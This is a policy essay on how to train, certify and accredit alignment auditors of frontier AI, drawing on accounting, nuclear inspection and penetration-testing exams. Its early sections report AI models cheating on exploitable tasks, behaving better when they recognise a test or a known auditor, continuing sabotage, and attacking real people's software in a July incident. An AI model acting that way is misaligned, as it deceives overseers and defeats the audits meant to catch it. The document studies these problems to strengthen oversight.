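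That evidence may already be out of date. In early November 2026, peralice, a researcher who builds tests for cheating, published a post arguing that models often keep cheating when a test is obvious. Four days later, Anthropic released Fable 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested models on a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line describing the task as part of a benchmark. Adding the line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

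This work covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time on most of the other traps in peralice's benchmark, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. An auditor who used only the traps would have judged the model remarkably honest.

Anthropic's own measurements support this. Its investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The system card gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction, so a reader cannot correct for it. cheema also finds the wording of the 43% figure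 confusing. Still, the figure is large enough that an auditor should hesitate to treat the other results as unaffected by test awareness.

Other developers have the same problem. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its newer models can often tell when they are being tested. When Apollo Research tested Meta's Muse Spark, the model named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. Training can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which training against scheming reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the test.

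### Models that adapt to who is asking

Muse Spark recognised its likely auditors from the style of the tests. Transluce researchers studied what happens when a model can see its user's name, which is common in practice. For example, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, gives the model a logged-in user's email address.

*User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) tested Claude with 280 user identities in four equal groups: well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. Claude did the same tasks for each group. It predicted its own behaviour in dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests.

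| Measure | Well-known AI figures, on average | Amanda Askell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that it would act as it said | 1.4 percentage points lower | 5.0 points lower |
| Estimated chance of solving hard problems | 1.5 points lower | Not given separately |
| Grades for answers, out of 10 | 0.11 lower | Not given separately |
| How often it reasoned before predicting its behaviour | 4.0 points more | 25 points more |

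All the shifts are relative to ordinary users. Askell, who leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character, produced one of the largest. The fall in confidence was nearly eight standard deviations outside the variation among ordinary users. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat Askell's borderline requests as suspicious. AI safety researchers, who come from the same small community as alignment auditors, were only 23 of the 280 identities but had eight of the ten largest overall effects.

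The effect also appeared in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Among older models, GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in its reasoning in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models did so less than 3% of the time, although their behaviour still shifted.

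The average effects are small, and most of the measures concern what a model predicts or how it grades, not harmful actions. The researchers found nothing obviously dangerous. An auditor could also reduce the problem fairly easily by running the same test under several identities. The larger worry is that auditors' usual warning sign, a mention in the model's written reasoning, is disappearing while the behaviour remains.

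One response is to study real use instead. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model when it does not detect that they are watching. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on the Transluce study, objected that random samples of ordinary use do not let auditors anticipate new problems. Both are right. Auditors probably need both kinds of evidence, and they still need a rule for when the two conflict.

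### The case that there is already enough to teach

Alignment auditors have a common toolkit. The January release of Petri added 70 scenarios, as well as features that make tests look more realistic, according to Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). EvalDetectBench, which UK AISI researchers helped write, is also public and lets auditors check how easily models recognise a given test.

The main test design is also stable. *Automated Behavioral Audit* reports that Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview had an AI investigator work through about 1,150 scenarios in 2,300 sessions, with a separate model as judge. Anthropic's June assessment of Mythos 5 used the same design on a scale about a quarter larger. A newcomer could learn to run such an audit, read the transcripts and check the judge's scores.

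Trainees can also learn from worked examples, including METR's reports, the long system cards and the two investigations of the July incident. They could compare the UK AISI and Anthropic accounts to see where they differ, much as accounting students still study the McKesson & Robbins case.

The strongest argument for setting an audit standard now comes from accounting. The accountants of 1948 did not know how many frauds their methods missed, and their standards included little about method. They wrote down what careful practitioners already did and improved it as new frauds came to light. By this argument, alignment auditors could write a short standard now and expect to revise it often.

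This argument is persuasive about how to conduct an audit but much less so about what to conclude from it. A shared tool lets auditors run similar tests but doesn't establish what the results mean. Anthropic's researchers warn that failure rates may differ across models partly because testers haven't found the setup most likely to make each model misbehave. An auditor could therefore follow the common method perfectly and still rank two models in the wrong order. Much of the toolkit also comes from Anthropic, one of the companies under audit, so other developers and independent auditors would need to test it before a standard could be based on it.

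### What a standard could contain now

The three groups of accounting standards are a useful way to sort what is ready:

| Part of the standard | Ready to write | Not ready |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Independence, due care, and training in the common tools and test designs | A measured level of skill that predicts whether an auditor will find a hidden aim |
| Fieldwork | Plan the audit and record the access received; keep transcripts; have people check the AI judge's scores; measure evaluation awareness; vary the user's identity; count misbehaviour even if the model suspected a simulation | How much testing is enough; how to adjust a result for evaluation awareness; which method to trust when two disagree |
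| Reporting | State the methods, limits and gaps in access; report serious findings; allow a disclaimer | A common threshold for a material finding; a clean opinion on the model as a whole |

Li and colleagues already recommend that evaluators report awareness scores alongside safety results. Requiring this would take little work, and it would have helped readers of the Mythos 5.2 card if the auditor had also been required to estimate how awareness affected behaviour.

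The standard should treat good and bad results differently. If a model attacks a real person's software, the auditor can describe what happened and, under the rule from UK AISI's investigation, count it against the model. If the model behaves well throughout, the auditor can so far say only that these tests, with this access, found no problem. Readers may mistake that for a clean audit opinion, so the standard should specify the wording and forbid any stronger claim.

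An audit standard should also avoid prescribing particular test scenarios. Accountants can publish exactly how they count stock without making the count less accurate. But if alignment auditors published a compulsory set of tests, those tests could end up in the training data of later models, which could then recognise them more easily. The standard could instead specify how to build and check a realistic test, and leave each auditor to write new ones and keep them private until the audit is over.

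## Choosing a kind of scheme and who runs it

Even a short, provisional standard needs someone to apply it and a decision about what it applies to. A scheme can certify individual auditors, certify their methods, accredit the organisations they work for, or only register whoever does the work. The British government compared the first three in 2025 and decided to start by certifying individuals. For alignment audits, it seems better to start with organisations, because audits are usually done by teams and the organisation controls the team's access, security and conflicts of interest.

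| Kind of scheme | What speaks for it | Weakness for alignment audits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certify people | The certificate follows an auditor to a new job, and newcomers get a way into the field | A skilled auditor with poor access or a conflicted employer can still produce a poor audit |
| Certify methods | Clients know what they are buying and can compare results | A certified test gets weaker as models learn to recognise it |
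| Accredit organisations | The accreditor can look at staff, methods, security and independence together | The accreditor needs people who understand the work, and few exist |
| Register auditors | It is cheap and quick, and the public can see who is practising | Nobody checks competence |

UK AISI's sabotage tests on Mythos 5, for example, needed access to the model's full chain of thought, a clever method, and staff who could interpret the results. A certificate for one person or one method would have covered only part of that.

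### Why the UK decided to start with people

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. "AI assurance" is the department's term for measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It covers far more than alignment, including work such as testing recruitment software for bias.

The roadmap is partly an industrial strategy. The department counted 524 companies in the British market, employing about 12,500 people and adding £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. It forecast more than £18.8 billion by 2035, nearly nineteen times the 2024 figure, if the country removed barriers to AI adoption. BCS's June 2026 press release, *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, repeats the forecast, but in it an executive of the trade association techUK mentions only six-fold growth over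 a decade.

The department worried most about quality, because customers had no good way to tell a competent assurance firm from an incompetent one. Some individuals held certificates in AI assurance, but none of the certificates came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The department compared three ways to improve the quality of assessors, both individuals and firms, and left the certification of AI products out of scope.

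The department ranked certifying or registering people first. Firms could then show customers that they employed qualified staff, and newcomers would have a reason to train. It also had a British model to copy, the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a standard of competence for cybersecurity professionals. In the roadmap, registration means that an industry body assesses a person's skills before listing them, which is much more than California's register will require.

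Certifying methods could make audits more consistent and ease access to foreign markets, but it can be slow and expensive. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. Assurance firms also mix methods to suit each client, and the department worried that certifying a method early would imply a consensus that did not exist and make the method harder to update. These are strong objections for alignment audits. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a certifier that began work on a test for the first model in June might not have finished before the second came out.

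Accreditation would have given assurance firms a mark of credibility and a place in UKAS's public listings. But the department thought the firms' work varied so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and it saw few standards for the firms to apply. UKAS was developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, but this covered only a small part of the market.

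The objection about variety is much weaker for alignment audits, because an accreditor would face only a handful of organisations doing related work and could study each one closely. The shortage of standards is a real obstacle, but it is just as much an obstacle to certifying people, since an examiner also has to know what a right answer looks like. The department partly accepted this. It considered a regulated professional body premature and asked first for a code of ethics and a skills framework, both of which a committee can write without settling how to test a model.

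The department suggested auditing as the first specialism to certify because it was "relatively mature" compared with the rest of AI assurance. That description may fit checking a hiring tool for bias, but it is hard to apply to alignment auditing, where the leading teams still disagree about what a good result means.

### What the UK had delivered by December 2026

The government has spent money faster than it has produced standards. In the roadmap, it promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In January 2026 the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) announced that it would lead a Centre for AI Measurement as a "cornerstone" of the fund. The contract notice reproduced in Stotles' *Centre for AI Measurement* lists the contract's value as £10.5 million. If that comes out of the £11 million, about £500,000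 is left for everyone else.

The centre could still be the most useful part of the UK plan for alignment auditors, because accreditors need validated methods whatever kind of scheme they run. Its contract includes research on evaluation methods, focused on highly capable systems, and help for companies that want to validate new assurance tools. But the centre is at an early stage. In September it was asking the public for evidence to help it decide which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*).

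The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which is supposed to lay the groundwork for the profession, started in June 2026 for an initial period of one year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other core members are UKAS, NPL, the national standards body BSI, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute (a research body) and two independent experts. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what they should produce in that year:

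- a framework of the skills and competencies that AI assurance professionals need
- a voluntary code of ethics, and a process for registering people who follow it
- requirements for the information that clients should give their assessors
- recommendations on data standards and on compatibility with foreign frameworks
- recommendations on how the profession should grow, including the choice between certification and registration.

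Halfway through the year, the consortium appears to have published neither the code nor the framework, though it is not late yet. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that in September the deputy president of BCS was still describing the work as helping to build "some of the foundations for this emerging profession". Political support has also become less certain. By November, the government's website carried a notice that the roadmap dated from the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so the project now depends on a successor government.

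The core group includes no frontier developer and none of the alignment auditors described earlier. It has observers and an industry advisory group, and UK AISI is involved in the measurement work, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). Still, a framework written by this group will probably focus on the wider market, including hospitals, banks and public services, so an alignment auditor could qualify under it without ever having looked for a hidden aim in a model.

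### A programme for frontier auditors

In January 2026, four months after the roadmap, Brundage and colleagues proposed a narrower scheme, the Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program, which would serve only auditors of the most capable systems. It would consist of tiered certifications, specialty endorsements and "meaningful accountability mechanisms".

Tiers would let an auditor start with simpler work and qualify for harder work later. The paper's scale of four AI Assurance Levels is a natural basis for the tiers, because each level demands more of the auditor. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor relies less on trust and examines more of the company. At the top level, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard level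 1 as the best of current practice and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet do an audit at level 3 or 4, so the top tiers would be empty at first.

Endorsements would deal with the range of skills that a whole-company audit requires. One organisation might hold an endorsement for model behaviour and another for information security, and a third might cover both by subcontracting. A developer or regulator could then see that a firm with an excellent record in cybersecurity had never shown it could investigate a model's aims. Endorsements are probably the most valuable part of the proposal, and they would be easy to add to any of the other schemes.

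An auditor could be held accountable through the threat of losing its accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers and developers to protect good-faith auditors from legal action, but only if the auditors follow established best practice, so an auditor that didn't would risk losing that protection as well. They also want companies, philanthropists and insurers to pay for independent studies of how good auditors are, and to publish the results.

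The recommendation is addressed to "the AI evaluation ecosystem", but a specific organisation has to host the programme, hire examiners and hear appeals. The paper's authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all likely applicants. They know the work better than almost anyone, but they should not judge their own applications.

### Associations and personal certificates

Auditors have also begun to organise their profession. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, for example, is a community of practice that promotes auditing standards. Membership of such a body is informative only if it turns some applicants away and expels members who do bad work.

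Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* makes fairly demanding recommendations for professional associations. The Partnership, a nonprofit, wants associations to publish their membership criteria, vet applicants, keep a public list of members, investigate complaints, and expel members when necessary. It also wants the bodies that oversee the profession to reassess members' competence regularly. It suggests that members' agreements could give the association access to client information for oversight. This access matters a great deal for alignment audits. If a complaint says that an auditor missed obvious signs of deception, the evidence is likely to be in confidential transcripts, and an association that cannot read them cannot judge the complaint. Developers would have to agree to this access before the audit began.

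People who already work in the field support certification but do not expect too much of it. For *Going pro?* (2025), Groves, Winecoff and Bogen interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, model evaluation, standards and training on behalf of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The interviewees broadly agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should issue certificates. Some thought that standards would narrow what assessors looked at. Groves and colleagues conclude that certification is "not a silver bullet" and recommend modular tracks, so that a certificate shows what its holder can do. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common these views are, but the recommendation fits well with Brundage and colleagues' endorsements.

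Existing certificates for individuals offer little of this for alignment work:

| Certificate | What the candidate studies or is examined on | Model behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced in AI Audit, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors | Multiple-choice exam for people who already hold an audit qualification. At its launch in 2025, almost half was on AI operations, a third on governance and risk, and the rest on audit tools and techniques | Some questions on how to test AI systems |
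| AI Governance Professional, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals | Multiple-choice exam on AI law, risk frameworks, and how to govern the development and use of AI | Mostly as a risk for the company to manage |
| AI and Algorithm Auditor, from the audit firm BABL AI | Courses on machine learning, risk assessment, governance, auditing, and the statistics of bias and accuracy | Yes, but mainly measurable properties such as bias |

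An employer could reasonably value any of the three for the compliance audits that Illinois will require. None tests whether the holder can find a model's hidden aims. The ISACA exam's entry rule could even exclude some alignment auditors, since a researcher who has spent years studying deception in models may not have the audit qualification it requires.

### The state, a professional body, an accreditor or the market

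A state agency can make a scheme compulsory, and no auditor can threaten to take its membership fees elsewhere. But a state agency is also exposed to politics. In September 2026 the White House asked frontier developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. UK AISI had no legal power to insist on access. It got its access back after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). A government accreditor whose staff had to watch audits at American companies could lose access in the same way.

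Professional bodies usually understand the work and can discipline individuals. But they depend on their members and gain from a rule that makes membership necessary. BCS, for instance, has campaigned for professional registration and now leads the consortium designing it. In BCS poll results published by the Engineering Council, 82% of respondents said IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be registered, but only half said an independent body, such as BCS, should be responsible for upholding standards.

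An accreditor such as UKAS has less of a stake in the outcome because it does not sell audits, and it has long experience of judging whether organisations are competent and impartial. But it would struggle to find assessors, because most people who could judge an alignment audit work for the auditors or the developers. It would have to borrow them and exclude them from decisions about their employers or close competitors.

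The remaining choice is to let customers decide. This is quick, and it leaves auditors free to experiment. TechUK reports that investors have started to require evidence of assurance and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover. But the customer for an alignment audit is usually the developer, as it will be in Illinois. Investors and insurers have a better reason to want the truth, but they have no way to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one.

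Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI help set the requirements for assurance firms in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, and that UKAS approve the firms that meet them. They acknowledge that this would take a political decision to widen the institute's mandate. The arrangement would suit alignment auditors well, because the people who know most about the work would write the requirements and a body that does no audits would decide which firms meet them. UK AISI would have to stay out of decisions about individual firms, since it works alongside some of the likely applicants and tests the same models.

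An auditor could use a British accreditation in the United States fairly soon, in Illinois as evidence of competence and in California as part of their entry on the state's register, though it would not oblige any American developer to hire them.

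## Setting competence requirements: how nuclear inspectors qualify

An accreditor that approves audit organisations still has to judge how each one decides that its auditors are ready to work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made this decision about its own inspectors for decades. It trains them, observes them on the job, and lets them work alone only after experienced colleagues have vouched for them. An alignment audit organisation could do the same and show its accreditor the records. The harder part would be finding enough experienced auditors to observe the trainees.

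### How a trainee becomes an NRC inspector

Under the NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), trainees have 24 months to qualify. The usual route has five steps:

1. The trainee studies the law, plant design, emergency response and the handling of safety allegations, mostly alone and at their own pace. A journal lists every activity, and someone who knows the subject signs each one off. This takes several months, according to the NRC's *General Overview of the Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2023).
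2. The supervisor certifies the trainee at a basic level. The trainee can now carry out some inspection procedures, or small parts of them, under close supervision.
3. The trainee takes courses and does more supervised work, both in general inspection skills and in one of 17 specialisms, such as fire protection or cybersecurity. Where a course has a written exam, the pass mark is usually 70%.
4. A board of at least three people questions the trainee for about two hours. The trainee's own supervisor cannot chair it.
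5. A senior official certifies the inspector, who may then work independently.

The board mostly asks how the candidate would handle situations in the field. The NRC tells boards to ask few technical questions and not to test recall of facts. A board for alignment auditors could ask what a candidate would do if a developer withdrew access to training records halfway through an audit. A candidate who does badly can train further and face a second board, unless the first board thinks more training would not help. The chair also reports any weaknesses to the office that runs the programme, without naming the candidate, so the NRC can see when several candidates have the same gap.

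Two of the NRC's rules would suit alignment auditing particularly well. Trainees get credit for earlier experience if a manager records the reasons, so a researcher who has studied deception in models for years would not have to start from the beginning. Technical experts who have never qualified as inspectors can also help on an inspection under a qualified inspector's guidance, and an audit team could bring in a neural network specialist on the same terms.

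The NRC now has a second route for inspectors who will be posted at a power plant, and it is probably the better model. Two groups of successful inspectors broke the job down into tasks, which are listed in the NRC's *Resident Inspector Technical Proficiency Training and Qualification Journal and Instructions for Completion* (2025). One task is to pick out which of the plant's daily problem reports need follow-up. Trainees practise a task until they think they can do it alone, then ask a mentor to watch. The mentor records either "met standards" or "not ready yet", and explains why.

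Before the trainee moves to a plant, a manager watches them lead a tour and carry out part of an inspection. The final board then sends the trainee several scenarios 30 to 45 days ahead. The trainee investigates, decides what to do and presents the results, which is much closer to real audit work than a two-hour interview. Board members assess the trainee separately before they discuss the case, so the most senior person can't settle the matter by speaking first.

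The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups the skills it wants into four areas: law and regulatory processes, technical expertise, regulatory practice, and dealing with people. The International Atomic Energy Agency's competence model for regulators has almost the same four. Alignment researchers usually have technical expertise but may have had little chance to learn the other skills. NRC trainees must show, for example, that they can calm down a heated conversation with plant staff and recognise signs of wrongdoing by employees.

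Qualified inspectors keep training, and some take advanced courses in subjects such as electrical systems. An inspector who changes specialism has two years to meet the new requirements but does not need another board. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, managers should watch each inspector at work at least once a year.

### How British inspectors judge safety without a fixed rule

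Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) qualifies people faster, partly because it hires people who already have a profession. In *Help shape the safe future of the UK’s nuclear industry*, an advertisement for human-factors inspectors, ONR asks for a relevant degree, significant progress towards chartered status, and experience with safety cases, which are operators' written arguments that their plants are safe. New inspectors get a full warrant, the document that gives them their legal powers, after a year of training and mentoring. Until then, they may hold a limited warrant. A course on assessing safety cases helps them progress from the limited warrant to the full one. ONR (2023) also requires every inspector to take a legal refresher every five years to keep the full warrant.

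Alignment audit organisations will mostly hire experienced researchers and engineers, so ONR's one year is probably a better guide for them than the NRC's two.

ONR inspectors need good judgement because British nuclear law contains few detailed rules. Most conditions in a plant's licence set a goal and leave the operator to decide how to meet it. ONR's Safety Assessment Principles list what an inspector should consider when judging the operator's case. The engineering consultancy TUV UK (2022) notes that these principles are guidelines without legal force. The law itself requires operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. In practice, an operator has to add a safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

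The principles include some numbers, but these often set the range within which inspectors use their judgement. For workers exposed to radiation, the upper level is the legal limit of 20 millisieverts a year and the lower level is 1. An operator that exceeds 20 is breaking the law, while an inspector would not normally press for further improvements below 1. Between the two levels, the inspector asks what else the operator could reasonably do and compares the plant with good practice elsewhere.

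Alignment auditors need something like ONR's two levels. When UK AISI tested Mythos 5 on sabotage that it appeared to have started, the model continued it 14% of the time, and there is no rule for whether that rate is acceptable. With two levels, an auditor could reject a model above the higher one, stop asking questions about a model below the lower one, and require the developer of any model in between to show that it had done everything reasonable. But ONR's levels are based on decades of research into what radiation does to people. Nobody can yet convert a 14% sabotage rate into an expected amount of harm, so any level chosen now would be close to arbitrary.

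AI auditors can copy the questions more easily than the numbers. An auditor could ask whether the developer's conclusion would still hold if the model had recognised the tests, whether safety depends on a single safeguard, and what evidence would have changed the developer's mind. A short list of such questions would also begin to address the lack of shared rules, described earlier, about what a developer's safety case must contain.

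### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC also stations inspectors at power plants full time, the nearest nuclear equivalent to embedding evaluators in an AI company. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial in 1974, and the NRC posted 20 of these "resident inspectors" in 1978. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the NRC expanded the programme to every operating plant by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The NRC had about 150 resident inspectors in 2022. They visit control rooms, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and talk to workers who have safety concerns.

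Resident inspectors are NRC employees. The NRC bills plants for inspection time, but it chooses the inspectors and pays their salaries, so a plant cannot reward a lenient one. Federal rules reproduced by FindLaw require the plant to provide an office, while the NRC supplies the furniture and equipment.

A resident who works beside the same people every day may start to trust them too much. The NRC has several rules to prevent this:

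- A resident may stay at one plant for at most ten years, and should not normally return without at least four years of other assignments in between.
- Residents spend at least one week a year inspecting another site.
- They must disclose earlier relationships with plant staff, and the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees.
- Inspectors spend at least 50 hours a year at each plant on nights, weekends or holidays, at times the plant cannot easily predict.

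The ten-year limit is a compromise, because a resident who stays longer knows the plant better but may become less objective. NRC (1997) was already weighing objectivity against continuity, at a time when residents had become less experienced and more of them were leaving. The limit was still seven years in December 2022. The agency is short of staff again. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff in two years, mostly to voluntary retirement. That may have made a longer limit more attractive.

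Ten years at one AI developer would be far too long, because that covers most of the history of large language models. Two years seems a more sensible starting point for an auditor who works mainly on one company. The week at another site would be easy to copy. If both companies agreed on how to protect their secrets, an auditor who usually examines Anthropic's models could join an audit at Google each year and see which of Anthropic's practices were unusual.

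### A competence list for an alignment audit team

An accreditor could adapt the NRC's pattern to the methods alignment auditors now use. The list below is a proposal, and its lapse periods are guesses that the accreditor would need to adjust with experience.

| Role | What the person must show | How a qualified auditor observes it | When it lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead auditor | Can plan an audit, decide which findings matter, resist pressure from the developer, and write a conclusion that goes no further than the evidence | Sits beside the candidate through one full audit, then joins a three-person board that gives them a scenario in advance | After two years without leading an audit |
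| Behavioural tester | Can build a realistic test, check an AI judge's scores, measure evaluation awareness, and tell a real failure from a flaw in the test | Watches the candidate build a new test and rescores a sample of their transcripts | After six months without testing a current frontier model |
| Analyst of model internals | Can use activations to check a specific claim about a model, and recognise when they cannot settle it | Gives the candidate the data from a finished analysis without its conclusion, then questions them about their own | After six months without practice, or when a new model makes the candidate's tools unreliable |
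| Training-records reviewer | Can sample a developer's records, find what needs follow-up, and notice what is missing | Compares the candidate's choices with those two qualified reviewers made separately | After one year without a review |
| Company-controls reviewer | Can trace an incident from the first log entry to the fix, interview staff, and test whether monitoring works | Watches the candidate lead interviews and investigate an old incident | After two years without a review |

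Everyone on the team would first pass a basic stage covering the relevant laws, confidentiality, conflicts of interest and how to receive whistleblower reports. They would repeat the legal part whenever an important law changed. An auditor whose qualification had lapsed could keep working under a qualified colleague until they requalified.

The July 2026 hacking incident would make a good scenario for the board. If UK AISI shared the 43 transcripts, candidates could try to find the nine runs in which Mythos 5 affected real people and organisations. They would also have to decide how much it mattered that the model often reasoned that the people were simulated. A candidate who found all nine runs but excused the model's behaviour because of that reasoning would show technical skill but poor judgement.

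### How far the comparison holds

Nuclear inspectors study machines that change slowly. All commercial power reactors in the United States are one of two basic types, many have run for decades, and the industry keeps records of how their parts fail. Anthropic released three versions of Mythos 5 between June and November 2026. At that rate, a trainee who took the full 24 months to qualify would see nine or ten releases, and much of what they had learned about the first might be wrong by the end.

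The best reply is that supervised practice also teaches skills that outlast any one model. A good auditor knows which odd result to pursue, checks what the company says, and does not claim more than the evidence supports. The NRC treats knowledge of a particular reactor as an addition to a general qualification. An operations inspector who moves to a new plant stays qualified and has up to two years to complete training on its reactor manufacturer's design. The newer route for resident inspectors requires only four courses, and only one teaches a type of reactor. An alignment auditor could likewise keep a general qualification and spend a few days with each new model before auditing it unsupervised.

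This reply is persuasive about how auditors gather and report evidence, but weaker about how they interpret it, because the quality of an apprenticeship depends on the mentor's judgement. Nuclear mentors can justify their concern about a leak rate by pointing to plants where such leaks led to trouble, whereas alignment mentors usually never find out whether they were right to call a transcript harmless. Even the UK AISI and Anthropic teams disagreed about why newer models behaved better after the July incident. A trainee who learned from only one team might pick up its mistakes along with its skills. Trainees should therefore work under mentors from at least two organisations, and the mentors should record their own judgements before comparing them.

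Alignment auditing is also short of mentors, because the people best able to teach are the people developers want to hire as auditors. The NRC expects its managers to give mentors enough time away from their normal inspections. Suppose 30 people could each supervise two alignment auditing trainees for a year. The field would gain at most 60 auditors a year, and the 30 would get less of their own work done. That might be enough for the handful of companies that Illinois will cover, but not for a large public inspectorate. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit regimes and roughly estimated that public bodies auditing advanced AI in the US or EU might need hundreds of staff, as in nuclear safety.

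The NRC eased its own shortage by hiring people from the Navy's nuclear programme and the nuclear industry. The obvious equivalent is to hire from AI developers. Those recruits would know the work but could not immediately audit their old colleagues. California's register, for example, will bar them for 12 months from covered audits of matters they were responsible for.

Trainees also need something to practise on. NRC inspectors have a legal right to enter a plant, and trainees can go in with a mentor. In Illinois, a developer could argue that an auditor's right of access does not cover a trainee who is there to watch. An accreditor could ask developers to accept trainees as a normal part of an audit team. Until they do, trainees can learn much of the work on models whose weights anyone can download. Stein and colleagues recommend that auditors develop their methods on such models. Practising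 on them would be poor preparation for reading a company's incident logs or interviewing its staff, so those parts of the qualification would have to wait for a real audit.

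## Examining individuals on practical work: penetration tester certification

The quality of supervised training depends on the mentor, and alignment auditing has few mentors. A practical exam adds an assessment by people who did not teach the trainee. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their computer systems and report the weaknesses, have taken such exams for years.

A penetration tester's work is closer to alignment auditing than a nuclear inspector's is. The tester looks for weaknesses that nobody has listed in advance, and never has time to try everything. Breaking in proves that the system is weak, but a failed attempt shows only that this tester could not break in within the time allowed. Likewise, an alignment auditor who finds no hidden aim in a model has shown only that they could not find one in the time they had.

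### What the exams involve

CREST, a British nonprofit whose members are security testing companies, offers exams at several levels. The training company OffSec runs the OSCP+, a much longer practical exam.

| Exam | Practical work | Written work | Pass mark | Renewal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREST Registered Penetration Tester, for people with about three years' experience | 2.5 hours attacking networks and websites | Short answers during the practical | 60% in each of two parts | Every three years for government work |
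| CREST Certified Tester (Infrastructure), for people with at least five years' experience | 3 hours | 1 hour of multiple choice and a 2-hour scenario | Two-thirds in each of three parts | Every three years |
| OSCP+ | 23 hours 45 minutes, including time to eat and sleep | A full report, due within another 24 hours | 70 points out of 100 | Every three years, though the basic OSCP never expires |

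In the practical exams, candidates usually prove they have broken in by copying a secret value from the target. A computer can check the value, which leaves little room for dispute. One of CREST's sample questions gives ten marks for getting past a website's new login system and reporting the "trophy" behind it. OffSec hides one file for an ordinary user and another for an administrator, so a candidate who gains only ordinary user access to a machine earns half the points.

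Both organisations also test how well candidates explain their work. OffSec requires a report clear enough for a competent reader to repeat each attack, and a candidate who leaves out the required screenshot for a machine gets no points for it. In CREST's scenario, candidates may have to plan a job, judge how serious their findings are, and write them up for a client. CREST's assessors mark this part by hand, and it is worth a third of the marks.

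In 2024, CREST made its Certified Tester exam easier to run. Candidates used to take the practical in hotels at a few locations, on their own laptops, and an assessor had to check the setup. They now use a machine supplied by CREST at a commercial test centre, where an invigilator with no technical role supervises them. The new arrangement makes sense for an exam with many candidates around the world. An alignment exam might have only a few dozen candidates a year, so the older arrangement would suit it better, and an expert could watch how each candidate worked.

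An alignment exam should also differ from the OSCP+ by allowing AI tools. OffSec bans AI chatbots and automatic attack tools because it wants to test a candidate's own skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses. But alignment auditors routinely rely on AI investigators and judges, so an exam that banned them would not test the work auditors do.

### The British government's extra checks

A company that wants to test British government systems usually needs approval under CHECK, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). CHECK long required testers to pass particular exams, but it now requires professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, which the British government took as a model in its AI assurance roadmap. NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024) requires team leaders to hold the title of Principal and other team members to hold the lower title of Practitioner.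 The Cyber Scheme's *Transition of CTL and CTM qualifications* gives the deadlines as March 2025 for leaders and March 2026 for members.

According to CREST's *NCSC (CHECK)*, title holders must still pass a recognised technical exam and complete 75 hours of professional development every three years. The leader of each test must be qualified in the type of system under test, so someone qualified only on websites cannot lead a network test. This resembles the specialty endorsements that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI auditors.

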